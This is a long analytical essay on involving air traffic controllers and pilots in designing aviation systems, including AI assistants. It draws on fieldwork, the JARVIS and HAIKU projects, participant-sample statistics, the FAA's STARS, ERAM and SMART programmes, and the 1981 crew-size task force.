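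Shorter visits to seven other control rooms in France and the Netherlands showed that controllers might not use a design that copied only the information on paper strips. At Maastricht, a host who was not a controller said the staff had moved to electronic strips. In two days Mackay saw only one person use them, a student taking his qualification test. The others told her the strips arranged themselves automatically, "making them useless", and they all kept a pad of old paper strips for notes.

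Fieldwork like this can show what a new system would take away, but not that paper is safer. Mackay's team measured no difference in accidents or errors between paper and screens, and admitted starting with a bias in favour of physical objects.

Designers may see few dangerous events even in four months of observation, so they also use critical-incident interviews, a method the psychologist John Flanagan described in 1954. The interviewer asks about one event the person experienced, including what they noticed first, what they thought was happening, what they did, and what nearly went wrong. A nurse asked how she handles sepsis alerts will probably recite the policy, but if she is asked about the last alert she ignored, she may mention the patient's colour or a remark by his daughter.

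More general interviews can also turn up things that engineers have missed. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four pilots for about an hour and a half each. The pilots averaged 55 years of age and 9,230 flying hours. Three were test pilots who had flown fighters, and the fourth was a former airline pilot. One recalled a project whose engineers wanted the system to keep the aircraft out of forbidden airspace. He told them that the system could warn the pilot but must never stop the aircraft, because the mission might lie inside that airspace.

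The pilots reported no difficulties with monitoring the automation or working through checklists, and some found the questions irritating. Decades of research show that people tend to monitor reliable automation poorly, so Zhang and colleagues advise readers to treat these answers with care. None of the four pilots had experienced a highly critical event, so a critical-incident interview would have given them little to talk about.

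### Workshops and rough prototypes

Designers draw workshop scenarios from fieldwork. Without these scenarios, engineers and operators can talk for a whole day with different ideas of the job in mind. Mackay found that the engineers at the research centre understood air traffic control through its official rules and divided it into separate tasks, each with its own owner. They saw the controller partly as a source of data for the computer, and were surprised when controllers objected to typing in information that did not help them control traffic. Many took this for resistance to computers in general, although the team of controllers at Athis-Mons included computer enthusiasts.

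A workshop that leaves out the operators produces a different list of problems. *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 25-minute workshop with 20 people from JARVIS, a European project that develops AI assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports. Participants included managers, engineers, AI assurance experts and human factors specialists, but the account lists no working pilots or controllers. They wrote down their own concerns for three minutes and their teams' concerns for another three, then discussed one of the assistants for ten minutes in groups of six or seven. To limit the influence of hierarchy, the organisers kept people out of the group discussing their own assistant. They gave a badge to the group that collected the most challenges.

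Two human factors experts separately sorted the resulting 103 statements by topic. Their first scheme had 19 topics, and their agreement was poor (0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They defined the topics more clearly and merged some, which left 13 topics and raised agreement to 0.79. The most frequent topic, with 15 mentions, was human-centred design, mainly how to present information without overwhelming the user. Trust had 11 mentions. Error management, which included what to do when the AI is wrong or stops working, had five, and sharing tasks between person and machine had four.

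The four pilots worried much more about the last two matters. They also talked about explanations and trust, but their main concern was an assistant that could not keep up with a complicated situation and gave them more to do at the worst moment. One said of a research prototype that if it had been his co-pilot he would "throw him out my flight deck". The comparison is rough because both groups were small and answered different questions, but the difference is what one would expect if designers think mostly about how a system works and pilots about how it could fail. The JARVIS counts are also a poor measure of importance, since participants had a few minutes and a prize for quantity. One of their better questions, whether the project wanted an AI teammate at all or just "a smart system", came up outside any ranking.

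Designers can use prototypes to give people something to disagree about. *Reinventing the Familiar* (Mackay, Fayard and colleagues, 1998) describes a nine-month participatory design project that followed the fieldwork and involved members of the same team. The researchers wanted to keep the paper strips and connect them to the computer. Controllers and researchers acted out ideas with cardboard mock-ups, and in some sessions a hidden person watched what a controller did with real strips and projected the computer's "response" onto them. Designers call this a Wizard of Oz prototype. It let everyone try several kinds of strip long before any worked, and the researchers filmed the sessions so they could compare versions.

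The controllers changed the design in ways that the researchers had not planned. They wanted a link between strips and radar, so the team built a version in which tapping a strip made the aircraft change colour on the radar. One controller suggested also highlighting the aircraft's route. Several colleagues liked this, but others objected that students would stop memorising the routes. In the next version, one tap highlighted the aircraft and a second tap highlighted the route. Visitors and managers liked the idea of correcting flight plans directly from the strip, but the controllers generally rejected it as too complex. With the existing touch screen, the planning controller could make such corrections when it suited her, and the radar controller did not have to make them in the middle of his work.

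The same sessions showed the engineers that they did not need to build software that could decipher everything on a strip. Controllers write some notes for themselves, some for each other and some for the legal record. A computer does not need to read the first kind, and it only has to pass on an image of the second.

Even so, ENAC (2025), the French civil aviation university, reports that electronic systems have gradually replaced paper strips, and it has been training controllers on such a system for nearly 15 years. French researchers did develop the idea of connected paper further. *Strip-TIC* describes a later prototype with a digital pen and projected images, which they used in workshops with controllers. The switch to electronic systems suggests that controllers can learn to work without paper. It does not mean that the electronic strips of the 1990s were good enough, and Mackay and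 colleagues had said that their approach left room for replacing the paper later.

### From requirements to simulation

After trying out its ideas, a project has to turn them into requirements that engineers can check. HAIKU, another European project, developed such requirements for human-AI teams in aviation. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) lists 165 of them in eight areas, from roles and responsibilities to an organisation's readiness to use the system. Of these, 51 also appear in guidance from the European aviation regulator. The requirements apply at different stages of design. At the concept stage, the design team should settle who is in charge while the AI is operating. It works out how person and machine will interact while it builds prototypes, and deals with training mostly at the end. Staffing normally comes late too, but the paper suggests looking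 at it early because it can stop a project.

HAIKU applied the requirements to three prototypes: an assistant for a single pilot startled by a sudden emergency, one that helps a crew choose another airport, and one that takes over repetitive tasks from a controller who runs an airport tower remotely. Each review typically took a full day with the design team. The review of the startle assistant raised 27 issues, including whether the pilot could tell if the assistant was on or off, whether its guidance would interfere with other alerts, and whether the pilot would lose the overall picture of the emergency. The team could respond by changing the design or by testing the issue in its next round of simulations.

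The design teams found the reviews useful, but this report comes from the project that wrote the requirements, and nobody compared these teams with teams that had worked without them. The reviews were also conversations among designers. Designers can use a list to remember to ask whether a pilot will notice something, but they need pilots to supply much of the answer.

*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation* describes HAIKU's full six-step process, which includes a "Human HAZOP" between the requirements and the simulations. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method from the chemical industry, a group goes through each step of an operation and asks what would follow if it happened late, in the wrong order or not at all. Operators are valuable here because they know which steps people skip when a shift goes badly.

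Human-in-the-loop simulation then tests whether the design works when people are busy. HAIKU ran its simulations with licensed pilots and controllers. *Involving Hearing, Haptics and Kinesthetics into Non-visual Interaction Concepts* describes another remote tower project, in which sixteen professional controllers worked through four scenarios to try out spatial sound, vibration and body movement as sources of information. Mackay's last prototype also ran on simulated traffic, but the published account covers the controllers' reactions, not how well they handled the aircraft. Nuclear plants go further by testing the whole control room crew together.

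### Why people may prefer a design that works badly under load

Workshop participants have one thing to think about and nobody waiting for them, so an extra tap or a second screen hardly bothers them. A radar controller might be handling 20 aircraft, and each extra step takes time from something else. People may therefore sincerely prefer the version with more information in a workshop but perform worse with it on the job.

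Operators can anticipate some of this. The French controllers did not much like having information projected onto strips from above, because they were most likely to block the light when they most needed to read it. But their habits also change with the traffic in ways that are hard to recall in a design meeting. Mackay saw controllers talk less and write as little as possible as traffic became complex, although they kept touching the strips. An earlier French study she cites found that controllers wrote more as traffic increased. Perhaps the two studies observed different levels of traffic. A designer who needed to know how much a busy controller will write could not settle the question by polling controllers.

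Controllers who tried HAIKU's remote tower assistant said they would probably use it when their workload was high, partly to keep their own skills from fading. This is sensible, but the assistant can take some actions unless the controller vetoes them, and a controller under pressure has little attention for vetoing. Designers could plant errors, as in the storm example, to test whether busy controllers still catch its mistakes.

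When operators prefer one design but perform better with another, designers should not automatically choose the one with better performance. Operators may do poorly after an hour's practice just because the system is unfamiliar. The objection about students and routes concerned what would happen over years of training, which an afternoon in a simulator could not have measured.

### Keeping a log of issues

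By this stage a project may have hundreds of comments from operators, which are easy to lose. Controllers who had tested earlier French systems often told Mackay that their voices had not been heard, and ergonomists at the same organisation complained that engineers had underused their findings. An issue log makes it harder to lose a comment without anyone noticing. Such lists were important in repairing STARS, an American air traffic control system that controllers had objected to.

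Each log entry needs a description of the problem, a severity rating, a named owner, and a decision with the reason for it. For the disputed route display, the problem would be that students might stop learning the routes. Someone on the training staff would be a sensible owner, because the harm would appear in training first. The decision would read "accepted in part: second tap required". For the flight plan corrections that managers liked, the decision would read "rejected", and the reason would be the extra work for the radar controller. If the division of work later changed and the radar controller had time to spare, the team could look up that reason and reconsider.

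The severity rating should reflect how much harm a problem could do and how hard it would be to recover from, regardless of how many people raised it. If the JARVIS project had ranked its topics by mentions alone, what happens when the AI fails would have ranked well below screen layout. Operators should be able to see the log and challenge a rating, because otherwise the people with the most reason to finish on time will decide what counts as minor.

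Closing an issue as "solved by training" deserves suspicion. The HAIKU requirements paper calls it a poor strategy to train people to operate a badly designed system. Some problems do need training, though, and the pilots and controllers in HAIKU's simulations said they would want special preparation.

### Who should take part

Managers tend to send the people they can spare, or the ones who like new technology, to design sessions. It is better to list the conditions under which the system has to work and, for each condition, find someone who knows it.

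- **Novices and experts.** In Paris, students wrote the most on their strips, and a few senior controllers wrote very little until just before the next team arrived. A design based on the seniors would have given students too little room to write, and one based on students would have slowed the seniors down. Experts also may have forgotten what was difficult to learn.
- **Night shifts.** At night the Paris centre combined all its sectors into two positions, and the two controllers always sat next to each other, partly to make sure that neither fell asleep. A designer who only came during the day could easily separate them.
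- **Maintainers.** The printers at Athis-Mons broke down fairly often, and controllers then wrote the strips by hand. The technicians who repair such equipment know how it fails, how long a repair takes and what people do in the meantime.
- **Sceptics.** One of the four pilots had met several people who were working on a "cognitive co-pilot" and said he had never seen anything come of it. Someone like him will look for cases in which the system fails. He may also be wrong, and a simulation gives him a fair chance to find out.
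- **People from sites unlike the pilot site.** Aircraft stayed in a Maastricht sector for two to five minutes, but in a Paris sector for 25 minutes or more on average. Controllers at Maastricht could mostly react to what they saw on the radar, while those in Paris had to plan ahead. A tool that passed every test in Maastricht might be useless in Paris.

American studies found similar variety. *Real-Time Use of Paper in Air Traffic Control Towers* covers ten towers, where controllers in three positions marked their strips differently and for different reasons. In *The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic*, Durso, Batsakes and colleagues (2004) found that controllers used strips in much the same way across situations, but that some uses varied with altitude, staffing and how a team cooperated. One controller from each site would therefore not be enough if they all held the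 same position.

Mackay noticed that controllers at a centre run by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, behaved differently when a supervisor was present, so it would be wise to hold some design sessions without supervisors. Patients and passengers also need to take part, sometimes through other methods such as citizens' juries, because operators cannot speak for them about which risks are acceptable.

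### How many participants are enough?

Usability researchers often estimate the number with a short formula. If each participant has a probability p of exposing a given problem, then the probability that at least one of n participants exposes it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here (1 − p) is the probability that one person misses the problem. Raising it to the power n gives the probability that everyone misses it, and subtracting that from 1 gives the probability that someone finds it. Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer helped popularize the formula in the 1990s, and Nielsen gave 0.31 as the typical value of p in their studies of ordinary software. With five participants, the result is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%, which is the origin of the common advice that five users are enough.

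For rarer problems, five are nowhere near enough:

| Chance that one participant exposes the problem | 5 participants | 30 participants | 300 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 96% | over 99% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 3% | 26% |

A study with 30 participants, which is large for this field, will probably miss a problem with a p of 0.01. The remote tower experiment, with sixteen controllers, would have had a 15% chance of exposing it. Zhang and colleagues, who interviewed four pilots, are confident that a larger sample would have given similar results. They may well be right about the main worry, which all four pilots shared. But if one pilot in ten had some other serious concern, the formula gives only a 34% chance that four interviews would reveal it.

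The average value of p can mislead as well. Suppose half the problems in a system have a p of 0.6 and the other half a p of 0.02. Based on the average of 0.31, we would expect five participants to find 84% of the problems. They would actually find about 99% of the first half and 10% of the second, or 54% overall. The easily found problems raise the average, but the harder ones to find may matter more in safety-critical work.

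The formula assumes that one participant's chance of exposing a problem is independent of whether the others expose it. A workshop can easily break this assumption, because people follow the first confident speaker and colleagues from one team share training and blind spots. Suppose a display is unreadable in a darkened control room, and only the 31% of staff who work nights would notice. Five people drawn at random from the whole staff would have an 84% chance of including someone who would notice. A group drawn only from the day shift would have no chance, whatever its size.

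A workshop or simulation in which nobody meets a problem is therefore weak evidence that a rare hazard is absent. If 30 independent participants complete a trial without exposing a particular problem, each participant's chance of exposing it, p, could still be almost 0.1 at the usual 95% confidence level. This chance also depends on the trial's scenarios. If they cannot trigger a hazard, p is zero and more participants would not reveal it.

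A team can simulate a rare event on purpose. The French controllers wanted to be sure they could still handle the traffic if the radar and the strips both failed, and a simulator could test that. But it would only test their response to a failure somebody had already imagined. The team would need engineering analysis and records of the system in use to estimate how often such a failure will happen and to find failures nobody has thought of.

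## What happened when air traffic controllers were left out, and when they took part?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, has been replacing its ageing computers and displays since the 1980s. It gave controllers a large part in some of these projects and very little in others, so comparing them is a rough test of whether participation helps. *Air Traffic Control* (2004), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, reviews five of the projects. The FAA treated controllers in nearly opposite ways in two of them, STARS and ASDE-X.

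### STARS and ASDE-X

The Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS) replaced the displays and software that controllers use to guide aircraft near airports. Controllers and maintenance technicians helped set its requirements in 1994 and helped choose the contractor, Raytheon, in 1996, but they then had little part in the design. The FAA needed new equipment urgently, so it cut the time for development and testing from 32 months to 25 and bought a commercial product already in use in other countries. According to the project's human factors plan, quoted in the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Federal Aviation Administration's Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* (1997), the schedule "does not provide time for any human factors design development".

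ASDE-X (Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X) is meant to prevent runway collisions by showing tower controllers where aircraft and vehicles are on the ground, including at night and in fog. The FAA involved controllers and technicians from the concept stage through requirements, design, testing and deployment.

| | STARS | ASDE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Users' part in requirements | Substantial | Substantial |
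| Users' part in design | Limited evaluations until 1997 | Regular, including technical meetings |
| First site, planned | December 1998 | May 2003 |
| First site, actual | June 2003 | October 2003 |
| Development cost, first estimate | $940 million for 172 FAA sites | $424 million |
| Development cost, latest estimate in 2004 | $1.46 billion for 50 FAA sites | $510 million |

FAA officials told GAO that leaving controllers and technicians out of the design of STARS had contributed to $500 million in extra cost and three years of delay. GAO attributes the better record of ASDE-X partly to their early and continuous involvement. It found that they had helped the FAA set requirements that were neither too strict nor too loose.

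### What users found wrong with STARS

Controllers began to object in 1997, when they tried an early version of STARS. Like an office computer, it showed information in windows, which were opaque and could hide an aircraft. Controllers could change the brightness of the old display by turning a knob while they watched the traffic, but STARS required four keystrokes and a trackball. The old display also drew a tail behind each aircraft to show where it had been, while STARS drew a few widely spaced dots.

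The contract had required a shelf with room for a keyboard and two pads of paper. Raytheon's shelf met this requirement, but controllers had to push the keyboard and trackball into an awkward position before they could write. The requirement was so general that a supplier could meet it with a desk that was hard to use, which helps explain why taking part in setting the requirements had protected controllers so little.

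Technicians also complained that STARS and its backup system signalled trouble differently. The main system used colours and flashing images, while the backup used only colours, which could confuse a technician in an emergency.

The FAA then organised the evaluations it had skipped. Mead (1998), the Transportation Department's inspector general, reported the results to Congress in *Air Traffic Control Modernization*. The controllers' workstation had 98 human factors issues, and two evaluations of the maintenance workstations had found another 106. By March 1998, the FAA had designs that users accepted for 87 of the controllers' 98 issues, and the contractor had solutions for 47 of the technicians' 106. Icons, function keys and knobs replaced the windows. A team from the FAA, Raytheon and the two unions eventually agreed on 98 improvements for controllers and 52 for technicians.

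Some of these faults looked cheap to repair. In 1997 the estimate for making the windows transparent was $1 million and two months. The larger expense came from how Raytheon had built the product. According to GAO's *National Airspace System* (2002), the software that drew the screen was tightly bound to the software that calculated aircraft positions, so it was hard to change one without disturbing the other. The FAA had Raytheon separate them. It also stopped trying to deliver the whole system at once and tested new displays at El Paso and Syracuse while the old computers kept running behind them, which let controllers get used to some changes before others arrived. Meanwhile, the FAA spent about $90.5 million on temporary equipment for sites that could not wait.

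The project sorted software faults into four types. Type 1 faults could prevent an essential operation or endanger safety, and type 4 faults affected only inessential functions. Raytheon had to fix every type 1 and type 2 fault, and the others if the government told it to. Eleven weeks before Philadelphia was due to start using STARS in 2002, the system still had 5 type 1 faults and 68 type 2 faults.

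Mead thought finding the faults would be easier than deciding when "enough is enough". Controllers disagreed about which issues mattered most and how to solve them. Mead wanted the FAA to settle in advance how it would weigh safety, cost and users' acceptance, and which fixes could wait until the system was in use. Otherwise the discussions could go on indefinitely, because no design would satisfy everyone.

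### How far the comparison holds

ASDE-X's cost rose by $86 million because the FAA added seven sites for $80.9 million and Congress added $5 million for Dulles airport. The original work cost what the FAA had expected. STARS, by contrast, cost $500 million more than first estimated and reached far fewer sites than planned. Its estimated cost per FAA site rose from about $5.5 million in 1996 to about $29 million in 2004, although this comparison exaggerates the increase, because much of the software costs the same however many sites use it.

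The $500 million also includes work that the FAA would have had to pay for anyway. The first estimate was unrealistically low because it was based on an almost unmodified commercial product and very little evaluation by users. The later plan covered additional functions as well as repairs.

GAO attributes the same $500 million and three years both to leaving users out and to the rushed schedule. These causes are hard to separate because the rush was the reason for leaving users out. But a rushed project might have run late even if controllers had taken part every day. Raytheon had already missed a software deadline in September 1997, partly because it was slow to hire developers and had more software to write than expected.

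The systems also differed in difficulty. STARS replaced the display that controllers watch all day, and the computers behind it, at busy sites with different airspace and habits. ASDE-X gave tower controllers a picture of the ground. GAO also credits the ASDE-X managers' strong technical expertise. They might have run a good project with less help from users, and perhaps they invited users because they were good managers. When GAO reported, the FAA had commissioned ASDE-X at Milwaukee but had not yet equipped most of its airports.

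The other three projects in GAO's review are weaker evidence about controllers than its summary suggests. GAO concluded that the FAA had failed to involve the right "stakeholders" in three of the five projects, but in two of those, both satellite navigation systems, the missing people were mainly technical experts. Controllers could not have solved the problem that put one of them, the Wide Area Augmentation System, six years behind schedule and $1.5 billion over its estimate. The FAA did not know how to guarantee that the system would warn pilots in time when its signal was unreliable. GAO's *National Airspace System* (2005) lists insufficient involvement as one of several causes of the FAA's troubles, alongside underestimating the software's complexity.

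The Display System Replacement, a project of the same years that gave new displays to the centres handling high-altitude traffic, is a closer match for STARS. In 1996 the FAA signed two agreements on the project with the controllers' union. One named a national representative and a contact in each region. The other required a scientific evaluation of how controllers worked with the display, and a working group that included controllers dealt with disputes. STARS had no such agreement until September 1997. In March 1998 a GAO official told Congress that the display project was on schedule and within budget, while STARS would be at least six months late (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *FAA's Modernization Programs*, 1998). However, the display project had started from what was left of an earlier project, on which the FAA had spent ten years and about $1 billion, and no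 centre was using the new displays yet.

The most convincing evidence against the way the FAA ran STARS is the faults themselves. Working controllers noticed that a window could cover an aircraft soon after they sat down at the screen, and the FAA could have learned this from a trial with controllers in 1995. The evidence does not show how many of the three years the FAA would have saved by involving controllers earlier, or whether the finished system was safer.

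### Can controllers have too much influence on a design?

The Advanced Automation System, the display project's predecessor, was supposed to modernise towers, approach control and high-altitude centres together. IBM won the contract in 1988. The estimated cost rose from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion, and in 1994 the FAA cancelled some parts and cut back others. The chairman of the House subcommittee, citing GAO, said at least $1.5 billion had been wasted.

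The FAA set up teams of controllers to work on the displays and commands for this project. *Human Factors Lessons Learned in the Design and Implementation*, an article on several air traffic control projects, suggests that this one suffered from "too much information on user preferences", whereas STARS got too little, too late. Preferences often changed when a new group of controllers arrived, since each group was used to different airspace, so the developers faced requirements that kept changing. The article suggests that the FAA's neglect of working controllers on STARS was almost a reaction to this.

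Other accounts give different causes for the failure. GAO's *Air Traffic Control*, a 1990 report that shares its title with the later one, attributed an early delay of at least ten months mainly to unresolved requirements and poor schedule estimates. SEBoK's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)*, an entry in a systems engineering reference work, cites analyses that found inadequate consideration of what users expected. This can be true even if controllers were heavily involved, because a project can collect hundreds of their opinions and still fail to settle what they need. GAO also found the FAA's methods of buying software "ad hoc, sometimes chaotic", which could have caused the agency to lose control of the project regardless of the controllers' involvement.

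Unlimited involvement probably made the project worse, though it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the failure. The human factors article gives good reasons to expect some harm. Controllers who volunteer for design work tend to be more experienced, more skilled and fonder of technology than their colleagues. They find it hard to imagine how a less able colleague would use a display, and according to the article, designers must allow for "a below average controller on a bad day".

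People can also agree on a design that fails in use. An early version of the cockpit collision warning system included instructions such as "Don't climb". When researchers tested these negative instructions in a simulation, pilots responded wrongly half the time, sometimes by climbing. The developers removed all such instructions. A committee of pilots might easily have approved the phrase on paper, since its meaning is clear.

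The article's remedy is to give users a defined task at each stage, such as judging a prototype with a questionnaire, and to have human factors specialists check users' opinions against measured performance. These specialists stand to benefit from the advice, but the collision warning test shows what opinions alone can miss, and the National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) also recommends involving both users and specialists.

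MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that advises the FAA, drew similar lessons from the Advanced Automation System in September 1994. It recommended using controller teams at better times, collecting objective data to check their opinions, and having a procedure for weighing the ideal design against what was affordable. Five months later the FAA adopted the STARS plan, which left no time for these steps. By 2001, according to Mead, the agency had learned from STARS. In Nextgov's *New air traffic control system highlights need to consider human factors* (2001), he says that "you can't just have a meeting" about human factors.

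The FAA had a working example of the structured approach in the Center TRACON Automation System, which advises controllers on landing order and runway assignments. Harwood and Lee describe how its developers tested it at air traffic facilities early in development, when changes were still easy, and repeated the tests with active and retired controllers. The trials led to many changes. In a controlled test in 1996, the system raised aircraft operations from 102 to 120 an hour. This is evidence of greater capacity, not safety, and the only evidence in the human factors article that controllers liked the system is anecdotal.

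Structured participation also takes people's time. Mead found that the FAA had granted the controllers' union an estimated 516,000 hours of official time in fiscal year 1996, and that representatives spent only 12% of it helping develop and evaluate new systems. He recommended giving them a broader role in this work.

### ERAM

The FAA soon stopped applying these lessons. In 2004 GAO recommended that every new system have a plan for when controllers, technicians and outside experts would meet. In June 2005 the FAA ended a programme that had assigned controllers to the offices buying major systems. The FAA later showed that it had involved controllers in one new system and planned to consult widely on another. GAO still closed its recommendation as not implemented in 2008, because technicians had not taken part in the wider modernisation effort and controllers were only beginning to take part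 again.

ERAM (En Route Automation Modernization) was in development during those years. It replaced the main computers at the 20 centres that handle high-altitude traffic over the continental United States. The FAA planned to finish it in 2010 at a cost of about $2.1 billion. When controllers in Salt Lake City and Seattle began using it with live traffic, they found serious faults, including flight data attached to the wrong aircraft. In 2011 the FAA added $330 million and almost four years to the plan. The last centre switched to it in 2015.

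The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, says the FAA shut it out of ERAM's early development. It says the project recovered because the agency then brought controllers in to find faults and help decide which to fix first. The timing fits, and controllers using the system would have been well placed to spot a wrong label. But the union has an interest in this account, which supports its claim to a place in every later project. A union officer had made a similar argument in Nextgov's *Putting the controller in air traffic control* (2000), crediting the FAA's recent successes to controllers who "sat down with the stuff" before production.

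The recovery also had other causes. The FAA had added money and adopted a schedule it could meet, and the inspector general blamed much of the trouble on weak management of the programme and its contract. The controllers' help was probably valuable, but its effect can't be separated from the effects of the other changes, and the union gives them more credit than the evidence supports.

### SMART

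The question arises again with the FAA's newest project, an AI system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, airline schedules and controller staffing, to predict where congestion will form and recommend different routes or departure times. The FAA launched it on 21 September 2026 at the three main airports around Washington, D.C. Air Space Intelligence built it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million.

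NATCA, the controllers' union, said at the launch that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not say how the system would affect controllers (WWNO, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*). The FAA or the company may have consulted individual controllers without the union, but the statement does mean that nobody chosen by the controllers took part in the design.

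People do review SMART's recommendations. AVweb reports that FAA specialists in Washington study the system's data and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The centre passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. The company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that the tool is for traffic managers, who plan the flow of aircraft across the airspace, and that "the machine never makes a decision".

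This review does not give managers a part in the design. A manager can reject a new route but has no say in which delays the software tries to reduce, how it shows that a forecast is uncertain, or how much weight it gives to a staff shortage. The manager also usually doesn't handle the rerouted aircraft. Sending ten flights around a storm may suit the airlines and the command centre, but the flights may arrive together in a sector where one controller is already busy. That controller would know about the problem, but the procedure includes her only at the end.

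On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. On 10 November the FAA instead announced it was extending SMART to all 22 of its air route traffic control centres. It said the system had so far helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. These early benefits are plausible, but 180 flights in 50 days is few for such busy airspace, and the figures don't cover how the new routes affected controllers' workload.

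The expansion came 50 days into the FAA's planned 90-day validation period. Twenty-four House Democrats asked in a letter of 24 November what performance data had justified it and what safety reviews the agency had carried out, according to MeriTalk. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, replied at a hearing on 1 December that airlines and others had asked to try SMART on more routes. He said that the agency was validating it with airlines as a flight-planning aid, that it ran separately from the systems controllers use to keep aircraft apart, and that controllers kept their authority over separation. Representative Rick Larsen objected that if SMART really left controllers' work unchanged, the aviation unions should be saying so, but they were saying the opposite.

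Bedford's distinction matters because SMART does not run on the controller's display, so it cannot hide an aircraft behind a window, as STARS could. A bad recommendation also has to get past several people, and if it does, a controller can still keep the aircraft apart. But the distinction does not show that controllers are unaffected. When the FAA launched SMART, the transportation secretary promised that it would "reduce stress on air traffic controllers". The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated and adds that "SMART helps them do that". If the system is supposed to make their work easier, controllers are the obvious people to help design the test of whether it does.

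At the December hearing, Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford mentioned a safety officer assigned to the project and repeated that the tool was separate from controllers' systems, but did not name any benchmarks.

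## How have pilots, manufacturers and regulators settled who flies the aircraft?

A jet airliner of the 1950s could have five people in the cockpit, according to *Crewing Configuration for Single Pilot Operations*, while most now fly with two. The hardest fight was over the flight engineer, who sat behind the pilots and managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems.

*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the decades-long US dispute over crew size back to the 1930s. A 1948 rule required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft heavier than 80,000 pounds at takeoff. In 1965 the FAA dropped that rule and began judging the crew's workload in each new type of aircraft, and manufacturers began selling jets designed for two pilots. Unions could still demand a third crew member in their contracts. In 1970 federal arbitrators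 required a crew of three on United's Boeing 737s, but a year later they allowed Aloha Airlines to fly the same aircraft with two because Aloha flew in fair weather and light traffic.

In August 1980 the FAA certified the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, a new jet, to fly with two pilots. Boeing was already planning two-person cockpits for its 757 and 767. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, strongly objected to the FAA's decision. By most accounts, ALPA was preparing a nationwide stoppage when President Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981 and gave it 120 days to report.

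### The 1981 task force

The task force had three members. John McLucas, the chairman, was a satellite company executive who had run the Air Force and the FAA. Fred Drinkwater headed aircraft operations at a NASA research centre, and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf, a former test pilot, was the Air Force's inspector general. None of them represented a union, airline or manufacturer, although they were reviewing a decision by the FAA, McLucas's former agency. They borrowed most of their technical staff from NASA and the Air Force.

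They rode in cockpits on dozens of flights, tried a simulator of the 767's systems, and visited manufacturers in America and Europe. They also held ten days of public hearings, where they heard from six airlines, an airline association, two manufacturers, six organisations of pilots, flight engineers and aircraft engineers, and a retired general. Speakers could rebut one another at a later session. The public could send written comments, but no passenger organisation testified.

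ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that a third person gave the crew spare capacity when something unexpected happened. That person could look out for other aircraft, deal with distractions and help if a pilot fell ill. They also criticised the DC-9-80's tests, which had used test pilots instead of ordinary airline pilots and had not measured mental workload. The manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had removed much of the work. In their view, a third person with little to do would become bored and distract the others, and two people could check each other more effectively.

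The task force's staff analysed 230 accidents to American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. They classed 74 as crew-related, meaning that investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
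| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per departure than three-person crews but more per hour, because three-person crews made longer flights. The task force preferred the per-departure rate because most accidents happen near airports. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it.

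The task force concluded that the two safety records were "statistically indistinguishable", and therefore that two-person crews were "at least as safe". The second claim is stronger than the first. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, a rough 95% confidence interval puts the two-person rate per departure anywhere from half to 1.4 times the three-person rate, so there could have been a fairly large difference in either direction. However, two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures by then, which was good evidence that they were not dangerous by the standards of the day.

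Some evidence favoured the unions. In voluntary incident reports, two-person crews strayed from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. When three-person crews reported a near-collision they had noticed in time to react, the third member had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases, about what one would expect if all three were equally good lookouts. The task force gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them and many did not state crew size. It also rejected the unions' proposal to test each new aircraft with both two and three people, because differences in training and personality would probably hide any effect of crew size. That may have been correct, but it left the unions with no experiment that could support their case.

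The three members unanimously found that the DC-9-80 was safe with two pilots and that the FAA had certified it properly. They expected the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310 would also be safe with two pilots if they passed certification. They also adopted several of the unions' criticisms. They advised the FAA to consider adding airline pilots to its certification teams, and to test how crews coped when several pieces of equipment were out of order at the same time. They said manufacturers should make more use of simulated airline flights.

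The decision probably held mainly because ALPA had reportedly called off its stoppage and agreed in advance to abide by the result. The task force must also have made the decision easier to accept by hearing the unions in public, explaining why it discounted their evidence, and rejecting the suggestion that they cared only about jobs. The unions were also in a weak position. Jets with two-person crews already made 42% of scheduled passenger departures, and some other pilots' associations supported two-person crews. ALPA itself conceded that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary.

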